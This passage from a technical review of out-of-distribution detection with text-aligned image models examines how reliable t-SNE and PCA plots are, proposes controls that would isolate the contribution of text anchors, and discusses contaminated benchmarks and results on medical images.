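| DREAM-OOD | 38.76 | 92.02 |
| *BOOD* | 35.37 | 92.44 |
| NCIS | 33.89 | 93.32 |
| GOOD, energy score | 30.82 | 92.81 |
| GOOD, combined score | 17.70 | 96.28 |

With the energy score, GOOD does better than NCIS on FPR95 but worse on AUROC. The objection to changing prompt vectors is plausible for DREAM-OOD, but these results do not show that the approach is inferior in general, because NCIS also changes prompt vectors and does about as well as GOOD. GOOD also uses a slightly newer version of Stable Diffusion and fine-tunes an existing classifier, so its generated images may not explain all of its lead over DREAM-OOD.

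On CIFAR-100, GOOD reached 19.50% FPR95 and 94.68% AUROC with a generator that produces images of 128 by 128 pixels. With the usual 512 by 512 pixels, FPR95 rose to 25.66%, and Gao and colleagues attribute the increase partly to information lost in shrinking the images. The comparison in *GOOD* leaves out *BOOD* and NCIS, which both report better averages on CIFAR-100.

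## What can pictures of the space show?

Papers on text-aligned spaces often include pictures of them. Most are scatter plots in which each point represents an image or a text, after an algorithm has reduced hundreds of dimensions to two. DREAM-OOD allows another kind of picture, because Stable Diffusion can turn a point in the space into an image.

### How t-SNE and DOSNES work

The usual algorithm for such scatter plots is t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), which van der Maaten and Hinton published in 2008. It tries to keep neighbours together rather than to preserve distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure, which has four steps:

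1. For each point $x_i$, t-SNE converts the distances to all other points into neighbour probabilities $p_{j|i}$, using a bell-shaped curve of width $\sigma_i$.
2. It chooses each $\sigma_i$ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity, often to 30 or 50. Averaging $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and dividing by the number of points gives one value $p_{ij}$ per pair.
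3. It places the points on a plane at positions $y_i$ and computes similarities $q_{ij}$ there, using a curve with a heavier tail.
4. It moves the points on the plane to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities.

The formulas are

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}, \qquad \text{mismatch} = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

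The heavier tail spreads the map out. A similarity of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of about 2.1 on the bell-shaped curve $e^{-d^2}$, but about 10 on the curve $1/(1+d^2)$. Moderately dissimilar points therefore end up far apart, which leaves wide gaps between groups.

The mismatch has many local minima, so the map depends on the starting positions as well as on the perplexity. Papers usually print a single map, but *t-viSNE* (2020), a tool for checking such plots, computes 500 maps with different settings and displays 25 representative ones.

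DOSNES (doubly stochastic neighbour embedding on spheres) is a variant published by Lu, Corander and Yang in 2019. In ordinary neighbour maps, points with a high total similarity to the others tend to crowd into the middle. DOSNES first rescales the similarities so that every point has the same total, then arranges the points on the surface of a three-dimensional sphere, which has no middle or edge. This sphere is different from the one on which normalised embeddings lie. A normalised embedding of 512 numbers lies on a sphere in 512 dimensions, and DOSNES does not preserve the angles between embeddings when it maps them to three dimensions.

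### Why a tight cluster in the plot may not be tight

Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that round clusters in the data appear as separate clusters in a t-SNE plot if they are far enough apart. If each class forms its own cluster in the plot, most images probably have neighbours from their own class in the latent space.

The size of an island is much less informative, because t-SNE chooses a separate width for each point, which expands dense groups and contracts sparse ones. Bergam and colleagues show that the plot can hide large differences in the original distances. Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves $p_{j|i}$ unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Multiplying every distance by the same number also has no effect, because the widths adjust.

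For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so two spaces with very different cosines can produce the same plot. Suppose each space holds 300 dog images and 300 truck images, and all pairs within a class are equally similar:

| | Compact space | Loose space |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two images of the same class | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Cosine between a dog and a truck | 0 | 0 |
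| Squared distance within a class | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Squared distance between classes | 2 | 2 |
| Angle between an image and its class mean | 18° | 77° |
| Silhouette score | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The silhouette score compares an image's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the nearest other class. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the classes are barely separated. These values are calculated for idealised data. Both spaces give exactly the same neighbour probabilities, so t-SNE can produce the same maps for both.

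Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that any clustered dataset has a counterpart with the same possible t-SNE maps but an arbitrarily small fraction of the original silhouette score. They built such a counterpart for measurements of 2,638 single cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. If the data are first reduced with a linear method, as many researchers do, the possible maps no longer match exactly, but clusters of very different strength can still produce similar plots.

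When Bergam and colleagues changed the distances among 200 equidistant points by no more than about 1%, t-SNE produced strikingly different pictures. This matters for embeddings because random vectors in hundreds of dimensions are almost equidistant. t-SNE can also hide clusters that do exist. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found real datasets where neither different settings nor better optimisation revealed them.

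The distances between clusters are no more reliable than the clusters' sizes. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, report that people frequently use t-SNE and UMAP, a related algorithm, to study relationships between clusters, although the plots often misrepresent these distances. A plot in which "dog" lies closer to "wolf" than to "truck" is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings are arranged by meaning.

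### What happens to outliers

The most serious problem for OOD detection is that t-SNE pulls outliers towards other points. Each point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1, even if its nearest neighbour is extremely far away. To match these probabilities, the map has to place the point close to something.

Bergam and colleagues measure a point's isolation as the width of the gap between it and all the other points, divided by the diameter of those points. They prove that in a finished t-SNE map of a large dataset, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3, however extreme the outlier was in the data. In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers appeared in the middle of the other points.

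Bergam and colleagues also plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method, kept most of them separate. In another test, they added 1,100 distant outliers to 2,225 text embeddings of news articles, and the plot's clusters did not deteriorate. They conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for tasks that involve detecting outliers. In a t-SNE plot, an unknown image that is far from every known class could appear at the edge of a class's cluster, or inside it, even when a distance-based score would easily detect it.

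### DREAM-OOD's plots

Du and colleagues published a t-SNE plot of the image embeddings from their aligned encoder, with a black dot for each text anchor, to illustrate the compact clusters that their loss promotes. But as the example of the dogs and trucks shows, the plot cannot establish how compact the classes are. They also don't include a similar plot for an ordinary classifier, whose classes might form similar clusters.

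The position of a black dot is also hard to interpret. An anchor that appears inside its class's island has images of that class among its nearest neighbours, but it could still be far from all of them, which the alignment loss allows. For example, t-SNE can draw an anchor next to its own images when its cosine with them is 0.5, if its cosines with everything else are lower.

The plot contains no OOD images, so it does not show whether unknown images land outside the clusters. The assumption that they do is the weakest step in the argument that compact clusters help detection.

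A second plot shows only the class "hen", with embeddings of real images in purple and sampled outliers in orange. Du and colleagues use it to illustrate that their outliers come from regions where hen images are rare. A third plot shows the vectors from which DREAM-ID generates extra training images of hens. The orange points in both plots are artificial vectors, so neither plot shows where real photographs of unfamiliar birds would lie. Because the procedure selects outliers for their large nearest-neighbour distance, the second plot illustrates the selection rule but doesn't test it.

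The plot of hens and outliers may not show how much noise the method adds, because t-SNE could draw similar pictures for two very different amounts. The published noise value can be read in two ways, which place an outlier about 4.8 or about 0.83 from its starting point, while two hen embeddings can be at most 2 apart. Under both readings, an outlier is closer to its starting point than to another outlier generated from that point, so its nearest neighbours are likely to be hen embeddings.

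### CMA's plots

Kim and Hwang used DOSNES to compare the space before and after CMA, their method for narrowing the modality gap. They plotted four groups: ImageNet images, ImageNet class names, OOD images from the MOS benchmark, and OOD texts. In the original CLIP space, images and texts form two separate regions. They conclude that CMA brings the ImageNet images and their class names together while keeping them apart from the OOD texts.

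This plot is more informative than DREAM-OOD's because it includes OOD images and a comparison with the untrained space. A change from separate to mixed regions means images and texts have become neighbours. But the plot does not show the width of the gap, since a narrow gap can separate two groups of neighbours as completely as a wide one. FPR95 is also hard to judge by eye, because only a few points determine the threshold.

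Kim and Hwang also plot the space using PCA, which keeps only the two directions along which the data vary most. The plots include 1,000 image prototypes and 1,000 class prototypes from ImageNet, along with 1,000 random OOD images and a set of negative texts. CLIP and FLYP show a clear gap between images and texts, while with CMA the known images lie closer to the known texts and the OOD images lie closer to the negative texts. Known images are blue and known texts are orange in the DOSNES plot, but the PCA plots swap these colours.

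The prototypes make the known classes look less spread out than they are. If each prototype is the average of a class's images, as the term suggests, it hides the variation within the class, whereas the OOD points are individual images. The plot then cannot show how many known images fall in the same region as the OOD images.

One advantage of PCA over t-SNE is that two points are never further apart in the plot than in the full space, so a visible gap between groups is real. But groups that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the discarded dimensions. With 100 equally spaced class means, any two directions capture only about 2% of the variation between classes, and the plot would show a single cloud. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) likewise warns that PCA is poorly suited to identifying clusters, although scientists often use it for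 that purpose.

PCA does, however, show the modality gap well, because the gap lies along a single direction. Liang and colleagues' average cosines for CLIP imply that the gap accounts for about a quarter of the total variation among images and captions. The PCA plots are therefore good evidence that the gap exists and that CMA narrows it, but poor evidence of how well the known classes are separated from one another or from unknown images.

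### Turning points into images

Decoding a point with Stable Diffusion avoids the problems of flattening the space. Du and colleagues generated images from embeddings of "jellyfish" and "ladybug" with increasing amounts of noise, from 0.02 to 0.2. As the noise grew, the pictures became odd versions of the class and eventually unrelated things. The same happened with beavers, aprons and strawberries. This suggests that distance from the known embeddings has some connection with meaning, which a scatter plot cannot show.

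Mixing the text vectors of two classes usually gave ordinary pictures of known classes rather than blends or new objects. This may be partly because the average of two text vectors can lie close to both. If two text vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.7, their average has a cosine of 0.92 with each, which is an angle of only 23 degrees. DREAM-OOD's noise at 0.03 moves an embedding further, leaving a cosine of at most about 0.77 with the original.

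The generator probably affects the pictures too. Stable Diffusion was trained on real captioned pictures, few of which show something halfway between a beaver and an apron, so it may turn an ambiguous vector into the nearest thing that is common in its training data. Adding random noise to a class's text vector likewise tended to produce either a normal picture of a known class or something far from the original class, with little in between. A sudden change in the pictures may therefore come from the generator rather than from a boundary in the latent space.

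The image generator also affects how pictures of known classes look. Du and colleagues observed that ordinary prompts produce images centred on a single object, which look unlike the ImageNet photographs, while pictures made from image embeddings look more like them. The pictures also don't show differences in the length of embeddings, because DREAM-OOD rescales them.

A few example pictures are weak evidence, because the generator produces a different picture from the same vector each time it starts from new random noise. A stronger test would decode each vector many times and count how often a separate classifier recognises the class. Researchers could also pass the pictures back through the aligned encoder. If the resulting vectors were far from the originals, the pictures would be a poor guide to that part of the space.

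### Numbers to print beside a plot

Three simple displays would answer most of the questions these plots leave open. Each should use test images, because embeddings of training images can cluster much more tightly than those of new images.

- **Cosine with the nearest text anchor.** Two histograms, one for ID images and one for OOD images, show directly how much the groups overlap. A vertical line at the 95% threshold makes FPR95 visible as the share of the OOD histogram to its right. A second pair of histograms, using class means instead of anchors, would cover the case where images form tight groups away from their anchors.
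- **Distance to the $k$-th nearest training embedding.** Plotting ID images, real OOD images and artificial outliers on one axis would show whether the artificial outliers lie where the real ones do. For DREAM-OOD, it would also settle how far the outliers are from the hens.
- **A linear projection.** A PCA plot fitted to the ID images, with the OOD images added afterwards, should state what share of the variation its two directions capture. A share of 2% would warn readers not to interpret overlap.

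The histograms also need to be compared with chance. Cosines between random vectors in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.036, so a random vector's highest cosine with 100 mutually orthogonal anchors would typically be about 0.09, and with 700 such anchors only slightly more. An average cosine of 0.3 for known images is therefore far above chance, even though an angle of 73 degrees looks like a poor match. If the highest cosines for unknown images also cluster around 0.3, anchor similarity alone will not separate them from the known classes, even if a t-SNE plot shows well-separated clusters.

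## How well do these spaces separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and is text the reason?

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier published the broadest recent comparison of OOD scores in November 2025. It did not include a text-aligned classifier, but it is relevant because it tested the same scores on two very different feature spaces. One came from VGG-13, a convolutional network trained only on the known classes. The other came from a vision transformer that was pretrained at large scale and then fine-tuned on the known classes. Those classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader categories, and the 200-class Tiny ImageNet.

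Claros Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP only to sort the unknown test sets into near, middle and far groups. The main measure, AUGRC, is the probability that the system accepts an input it gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds. Its scale differs between test sets, so they ranked the scores within each test and identified which were statistically tied for first place.

Scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at detecting misclassified known images on both networks. For unknown images, the best scores depended on the network. On VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit did well on near-OOD images. Scores that use the geometry of the embeddings, such as distance to the decision boundary or similarity to a typical embedding of each class, did better on more distant images. On the transformer, according to the abstract, two other scores were consistently competitive, one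 based on gradients and one on how well the main directions of the known data can reconstruct an embedding. The softmax-based scores are rated more highly in the conclusion, so the ranking on the transformer is less clear.

Of these scores, similarity to a typical class embedding is the closest to comparing an image with a text anchor. It was often among the best on VGG-13 but contributed less on the transformer, possibly because fine-tuning had changed the positions of the classes. So a single reference vector per class is not a good basis for detection in every feature space. It may work better in a text-aligned network, which is trained with the same comparison, but that can't be confirmed from this study. The two networks also differ in architecture, size and pretraining, so it is unclear which of these differences caused different scores to perform best.

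### Isolating the effect of text

When researchers train an image encoder from scratch with frozen text anchors, the text can influence it only in a limited way. The loss depends on the dot products between embeddings and anchors. If someone rotated all the anchors together, an encoder that ends in a linear layer could rotate its embeddings to match, and the loss would be the same. What the text contributes is therefore the set of cosines between the anchors. For 100 classes, that is 4,950 numbers stating how similar each pair of classes is. (DREAM-OOD's image generation is different, because the generator needs the actual directions.)

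The closest existing control is a test by Chen and colleagues, in which TagFog detected unknown images less well with random vectors as anchors than with descriptions. But random vectors lie almost at right angles to one another, while text anchors tend to be more similar. At the same temperature, this similarity puts more pressure on the classes to become compact. The random anchors may therefore have done worse because of their spacing rather than their lack of meaning.

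There appears to be no published test of text-aligned training that separates these two explanations. Harun and colleagues' frozen, evenly spaced directions improved detection compared with trainable ones, but they did not compare them with text anchors. A decisive experiment would train the same network on the same data with five kinds of class vector:

| Class vectors | What the comparison would test |
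|---|---|
| Text anchors | The method itself |
| The same anchors, shuffled among the classes | Whether the right meaning matters when the spacing is unchanged |
| Evenly spaced vectors | Whether any fixed, well-separated targets would do |
| Vectors learned during training | Whether fixing the targets helps |
| Class means from an image-only model | Whether the similarities have to come from language |

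The shuffled anchors are the most important control. Shuffling keeps the same set of cosines between anchors but changes which class each anchor belongs to, so "dog" might be close to "truck" and far from "wolf". Each kind of anchor would need its own temperature tuning and several training runs to measure chance variation. Near-OOD and far-OOD results should also be reported separately, since meaningful anchors could help with one and harm the other.

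Text shaped CLIP's image encoder as well as its class vectors, so a control for the effect of text has to begin with pretraining. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, which learns from images alone, with the same architecture and data until both reached similar accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP's embeddings captured more about object categories and written text, while DINO's responded more to colours and styles. This suggests that text supervision might help detect unknown objects, and image-only training might help detect unfamiliar styles. The study mainly tested the models on visual question answering, but the same pair would be well suited to a detection test.

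### Text vectors and learned vectors on the same encoder

A simpler comparison keeps CLIP's image encoder fixed and changes only the class vectors. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, provide the numbers for one. They tested zero-shot CLIP, which compares an image with text vectors, and a linear probe, which learns one weight vector per class from labelled images. Both used the same frozen CLIP-B/16 image encoder. A separate ResNet-18 classifier used no text at all. The table gives AUROC in percent for one near-OOD and one far-OOD test set, with maximum softmax probability as the score:

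| Known classes | Near / far unknown images | ResNet-18 | Linear probe | Text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 83.16 / 81.25 | 79.90 / 93.30 | 73.99 / 82.19 |
| 19 satellite classes | Other satellite classes / digits | 94.91 / 99.78 | 96.32 / 99.94 | 72.50 / 90.56 |
| 23 textures | Other textures / digits | 71.53 / 86.66 | 80.74 / 96.40 | 59.63 / 85.96 |
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO / iNaturalist | 77.66 / 87.06 | 76.92 / 89.07 | 75.06 / 88.54 |
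| ImageNet-1k, altered test images | NINCO / iNaturalist | 63.91 / 76.25 | 60.40 / 74.91 | 66.17 / 81.90 |

The learned vectors do better than the text vectors in all of the first four rows. The difference is small on ImageNet and very large on satellite images and textures. The probe classified 99.59% of satellite images correctly and the text vectors 70.12%, so CLIP's image embeddings contain the information needed to classify them. The weakness is in the class names, or in how CLIP connects them with the images.

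Changing the score does not solve this problem. MCM, which uses a much higher temperature, reached 71.85% on the held-out satellite classes and 61.84% on the held-out textures. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also report that negative labels bring no gain on these datasets, but their detailed results support this only for near-OOD images, where NegLabel scored 65.85% on satellite images and 55.03% on textures. On far-OOD images, NegLabel scored higher than MCM, with 98.49% against 86.81% for satellite classes and 90.67% against 86.91% for textures. A word unlike any satellite class can help reject a handwritten digit but is little help in rejecting an unlisted type of land.

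The probe benefits from labelled training images, which zero-shot CLIP doesn't need. Text vectors are therefore a useful substitute when such images are missing, but they were not the better choice here, where plenty were available.

The last row is an exception because the text vectors do best. Its known images include corrupted photographs, drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, all of which a detector should accept. The other two classifiers probably do worse because they learned what ImageNet's training photographs look like, whereas the text vector for "dog" is not tied to a particular set of photographs. Text vectors are also unaffected by labelling errors. When about 40% of the CIFAR-100 training labels were wrong, the near-OOD AUROC fell from 83.16% to 71.56% for the ResNet and from 79.90% to 74.55% for the probe.

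### Do text-based and image-based detectors make different mistakes?

COOkeD combines the three classifiers by averaging their class probabilities. Its standard score is the entropy of the average, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

Suppose the three classifiers are given an image of an unknown animal. One predicts dog, another wolf and the third fox, each with 90% confidence and 5% for each of the other two classes. Averaging the probabilities for each class gives one third for all three, which suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Averaging the three confidence values instead would still give 90% and hide the disagreement. In the experiments, averaging the confidences consistently gave the worst results.

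On ImageNet-1k, the combination raised AUROC from 77.66% for the best single classifier to 82.22% on NINCO, and from 89.07% to 93.01% on iNaturalist, using the highest averaged probability as the score. The classifiers must make partly different mistakes, because averaging three identical detectors would not improve AUROC. But on the held-out satellite classes and textures, the combination did worse than the linear probe alone. The average weights all classifiers equally, so a poor text classifier has as much influence as a good probe.

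The differences between the classifiers may not come from text. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also combined image-only networks and reported these AUROCs, averaged over the near and far groups:

| Combination | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-1k, altered test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 alone | 79.24 | 64.50 |
| ResNet-18 and a vision transformer | 82.93 | 66.97 |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer | 84.00 | 67.04 |
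| ResNet-18 and text vectors | 83.50 | 70.14 |
| ResNet-18, text vectors and linear probe | 84.08 | 68.70 |

On ordinary ImageNet images, three image-only networks match the combination with text, but they have about ten times as many trained parameters. Text has a clearer advantage on the altered images, where adding the probe makes the result worse. This advantage is the strongest evidence in *COOkeD* that text-based detection contributes something that other image classifiers don't.

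A good score can also make the combination unnecessary. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 81.36% on ImageNet-1k's near group and 96.53% on its far group with SCALE, a score that rescales a network's internal activations. COOkeD, which combines the same ResNet-50 with CLIP-B/16, reached 76.28% and 93.48%.

### Known classes hidden in the test sets

Many of these comparisons rely on OOD test sets that mistakenly include objects from known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) searched 400 random images from each of the usual OOD sets for ImageNet-1k for objects from its thousand classes. Some sets include whole categories that overlap with a known class. Places has hayfields, for example, and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases a known object appears by chance, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

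These hidden objects limit the FPR95 that even an ideal detector could reach. If it recognised known objects in these images as reliably as in ImageNet's own test images, it would accept 95% of the images that contain one. The last column is calculated on that assumption:

| Test set | Images containing a known class (%) | FPR95 of an ideal detector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 57 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 40 |
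| Textures | 25.6 | 24 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5 | 2 |

Of the four far-OOD sets in the MOS benchmark, Places is therefore badly affected, Textures moderately and iNaturalist hardly at all. The inspection did not cover SUN, but SUN may well have similar problems because, like Places, it consists of scenes with many objects. The percentages apply to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and would be lower for ImageNet-100, which DREAM-OOD and TagFog used.

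Some published results are better than this ideal. MCM's FPR95 on Places was 46.20%, so it must have rejected many images that contain a known object. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) reports an FPR95 of 11.77% on Textures for the nearest-neighbour score with an ordinary ResNet-50. This rate may be low partly because the model fails to recognise known objects in unusual close-ups.

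Bitterwolf and colleagues show how this can penalise the better model. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole, gave the image low confidence and got credit for rejecting it. Removing such images from Places lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 19.6 points with softmax confidence and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis score, so it also changed how the scores compare.

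Contamination also affects the evidence on text alignment. Image-only fine-tuning beat CMA on near-OOD detection only because of its results on SSB-hard, where two fifths of the images contain known classes. CMA's lower FPR95 on NINCO is therefore more trustworthy.

### What clean images reveal about pretraining

In response, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a clean test set of 64 categories that do not overlap with any ImageNet class. They checked every image themselves and removed those with even a partly visible or doubtful known object. They also applied class definitions strictly, so a Sumatran orangutan does not count as unknown, because ImageNet has a general orangutan class. NINCO is still in use, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it alongside ImageNet-OOD, another manually cleaned set with 31,807 images in 637 categories.

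Zero-shot CLIP did poorly on NINCO. With CLIP-B/16 and MCM, the average FPR95 over the 64 categories was 79.8%. A larger CLIP model had an FPR95 of 67.1%, while an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had 62.1% with its best score. *COOkeD* later reported a similar AUROC on NINCO for the smaller CLIP model, 75.06% compared with the earlier 74.9%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared vision transformers of the same size with different pretraining. All were then trained on ImageNet-1k. The FPR95 is for each model's best score:

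| Pretraining | ImageNet accuracy (%) | FPR95 on NINCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 57.1 |
| CLIP's image-text pairs | 86.2 | 53.7 |
| CLIP's pairs, then about 12,000 ImageNet categories | 87.0 | 39.1 |
| About 21,000 ImageNet categories | 86.0 | 27.5 |

CLIP pretraining raised accuracy by 5 points but lowered FPR95 by only 3.4. Pretraining on detailed category labels gave about the same accuracy and nearly halved the remaining errors. These results make it unlikely that text supervision is necessary for a good detection space, or that high accuracy alone guarantees one. However, the models also differ in other details of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text instead of labels.

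Zero-shot CLIP's cosine scores did have an advantage on simple artificial images, where they performed well, and cosine-based scores also failed less often on other networks. Detectors using Mahalanobis and related scores often accepted completely black, white or grey images as known, which could matter if a camera fails. A detector can evidently pass many natural-image tests and still accept an image that any person would reject.

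### Has CLIP already seen the unknown classes?

CLIP's training data almost certainly include many of the "unknown" classes in these benchmarks, so Miyai and colleagues define an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has listed, whether or not the training data included its class. They also reject a second common definition, under which an image is OOD if the model cannot or should not generalise to it. If the user has listed only "dog" and "truck", a wolf is OOD even though CLIP may recognise it.

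Defining the task by the user's list of classes matches the practical problem. Someone sorting photographs of dogs and trucks needs to reject wolves, whether or not the detector has seen wolves before. That user can reasonably compare CLIP with a classifier trained from scratch, since both must make the same decision about the same images. Prior knowledge of wolves is a real advantage, because the wolves in next year's photographs will mostly look like those on the web today.

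The comparison is much less useful for explaining why CLIP works, because it changes the amount of data, the architecture and the training method along with the use of text. It also doesn't test whether CLIP can detect things that were absent from its training data. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls this problem information leakage and warns that some methods may identify categories seen in training instead of inferring that an image is unfamiliar. NegLabel is open to this objection, because its best evidence that an image is unfamiliar is often a good match with a word that isn't one of the classifier's labels.

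Some evidence suggests that exposure alone does not explain good detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on 21,000 ImageNet categories did not help substantially more with the NINCO categories that overlap with them. One of their best detectors accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as known, usually as sea lions, even though a similar network with the 21,000 category labels identified 92% of them as fur seals. Seeing a class during pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will flag it as unfamiliar when a shorter list of labels omits it.

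*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) measured the distance between datasets of known classes and 15 million of CLIP's pretraining images. It found no clear correlation between this distance and how well CLIP detected unknown images. But the sample covers less than 4% of CLIP's 400 million training pairs, and distances for whole datasets of known classes don't measure CLIP's exposure to particular unknown classes.

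Other results suggest that familiarity does matter. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that the choice of training data affected a CLIP model's out-of-distribution detection more than the amount. It also found that detection correlated strongly with zero-shot accuracy on the known classes. A direct test would be to train two CLIP models, one with a category in its data and one without, and compare how well they reject that category.

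In tests by Yang and colleagues, the image-only DINOv2 detected other visual domains almost perfectly, which suggests that exposure is not unique to models that use text. When the researchers fine-tuned an image-only model on a single domain, its embeddings became narrower and its detection generally got worse. Broad training may therefore explain much of CLIP's success on far-OOD images. DREAM-OOD and TagFog train their image encoders from scratch, so the encoders avoid this kind of exposure, although DREAM-OOD's image generator has seen many unknown classes.

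### Medical images

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested text-based detection on medical images, which are far from everyday photographs. CLIP-like medical models were given two known classes at a time. For retinal images, the known classes were normal and diabetic retinopathy, and the unknown classes were glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. For lung tissue, the known classes were benign tissue and one type of cancer, and the unknown class was a second type of cancer. For chest X-rays, the known classes were normal lungs and pneumonia, and the unknown class was COVID-19 pneumonia.

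A second test kept the same diagnoses but changed the type of image, for example from X-ray to CT, or from lung tissue to colon tissue. Ju and colleagues count these images as OOD, whereas Humblot-Renaux and colleagues count altered images of known classes as ID. A third test used 300 ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table gives AUROC in percent for the model that best recognised the known classes in each field, without further training:

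| Images and model | Score | Unknown disease | Changed image type | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, FLAIR | Highest cosine | 40.3 | 42.8 | 73.8 |
| | MCM | 53.9 | 42.4 | 76.4 |
| | MCM with detailed prompts | 66.7 | 87.7 | 82.4 |
| Chest, UniMed-CLIP | Highest cosine | 44.0 | 62.5 | 47.2 |
| | MCM | 53.7 | 75.9 | 62.9 |
| | MCM with detailed prompts | 71.1 | 82.5 | 35.1 |
| Lung tissue, QuiltNet | Highest cosine | 60.9 | 38.1 | 83.2 |
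| | MCM | 55.9 | 39.8 | 51.9 |
| | MCM with detailed prompts | 63.0 | 37.5 | 59.3 |

With MCM, detection of an unknown disease is barely better than chance in all three fields, even though the models recognise the known classes. FLAIR, for example, distinguished healthy retinas from diabetic retinopathy with an AUROC of 94.28%. The link between accuracy and detection found for general CLIP models therefore does not hold reliably here.

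Ju and colleagues' detailed prompts add information such as the type of scan, the part of the body and the appearance of the damage. They improve detection of unknown diseases in every field, by 7 to 17 points over MCM, which supports the idea that a bare class name can be a poor anchor. Fine-tuning on 50 images per class also helps, and using both gives the best AUROC for an unknown disease, 77.9%. But the detailed prompts make the chest model worse at rejecting photographs.

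Simpler prompts reduced that model's AUROC on photographs to about 13%, so a photograph scored higher than a chest image in about 87% of pairs. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models confidently assign nearly all natural images to one class. MCM is vulnerable to this because it ignores overall similarity, so a photograph far from both "normal" and "pneumonia" can still score highly if it is slightly closer to one of them. For the tissue model, the highest cosine detects photographs much better than MCM does.

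The general-purpose Meta CLIP shows the reverse pattern. It could not classify the medical images, but it separated them from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 99%. Ju and colleagues attribute this to its limited medical training. A model that represents photographs well can easily distinguish them from medical scans, even if it cannot classify the scans.

None of the methods in this comparison is an image-only classifier, so the results do not show whether text caused the failures. Ordinary classifiers also have difficulties with medical images. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier cite OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues that tested 24 scores on tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans. Many scores that work on everyday photographs failed on these medical images, and those based on embeddings generally did better than those based on class probabilities. Running the same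 scores on a medical CLIP model's image embeddings, with and without its text vectors, would show how much of the problem comes from the text.
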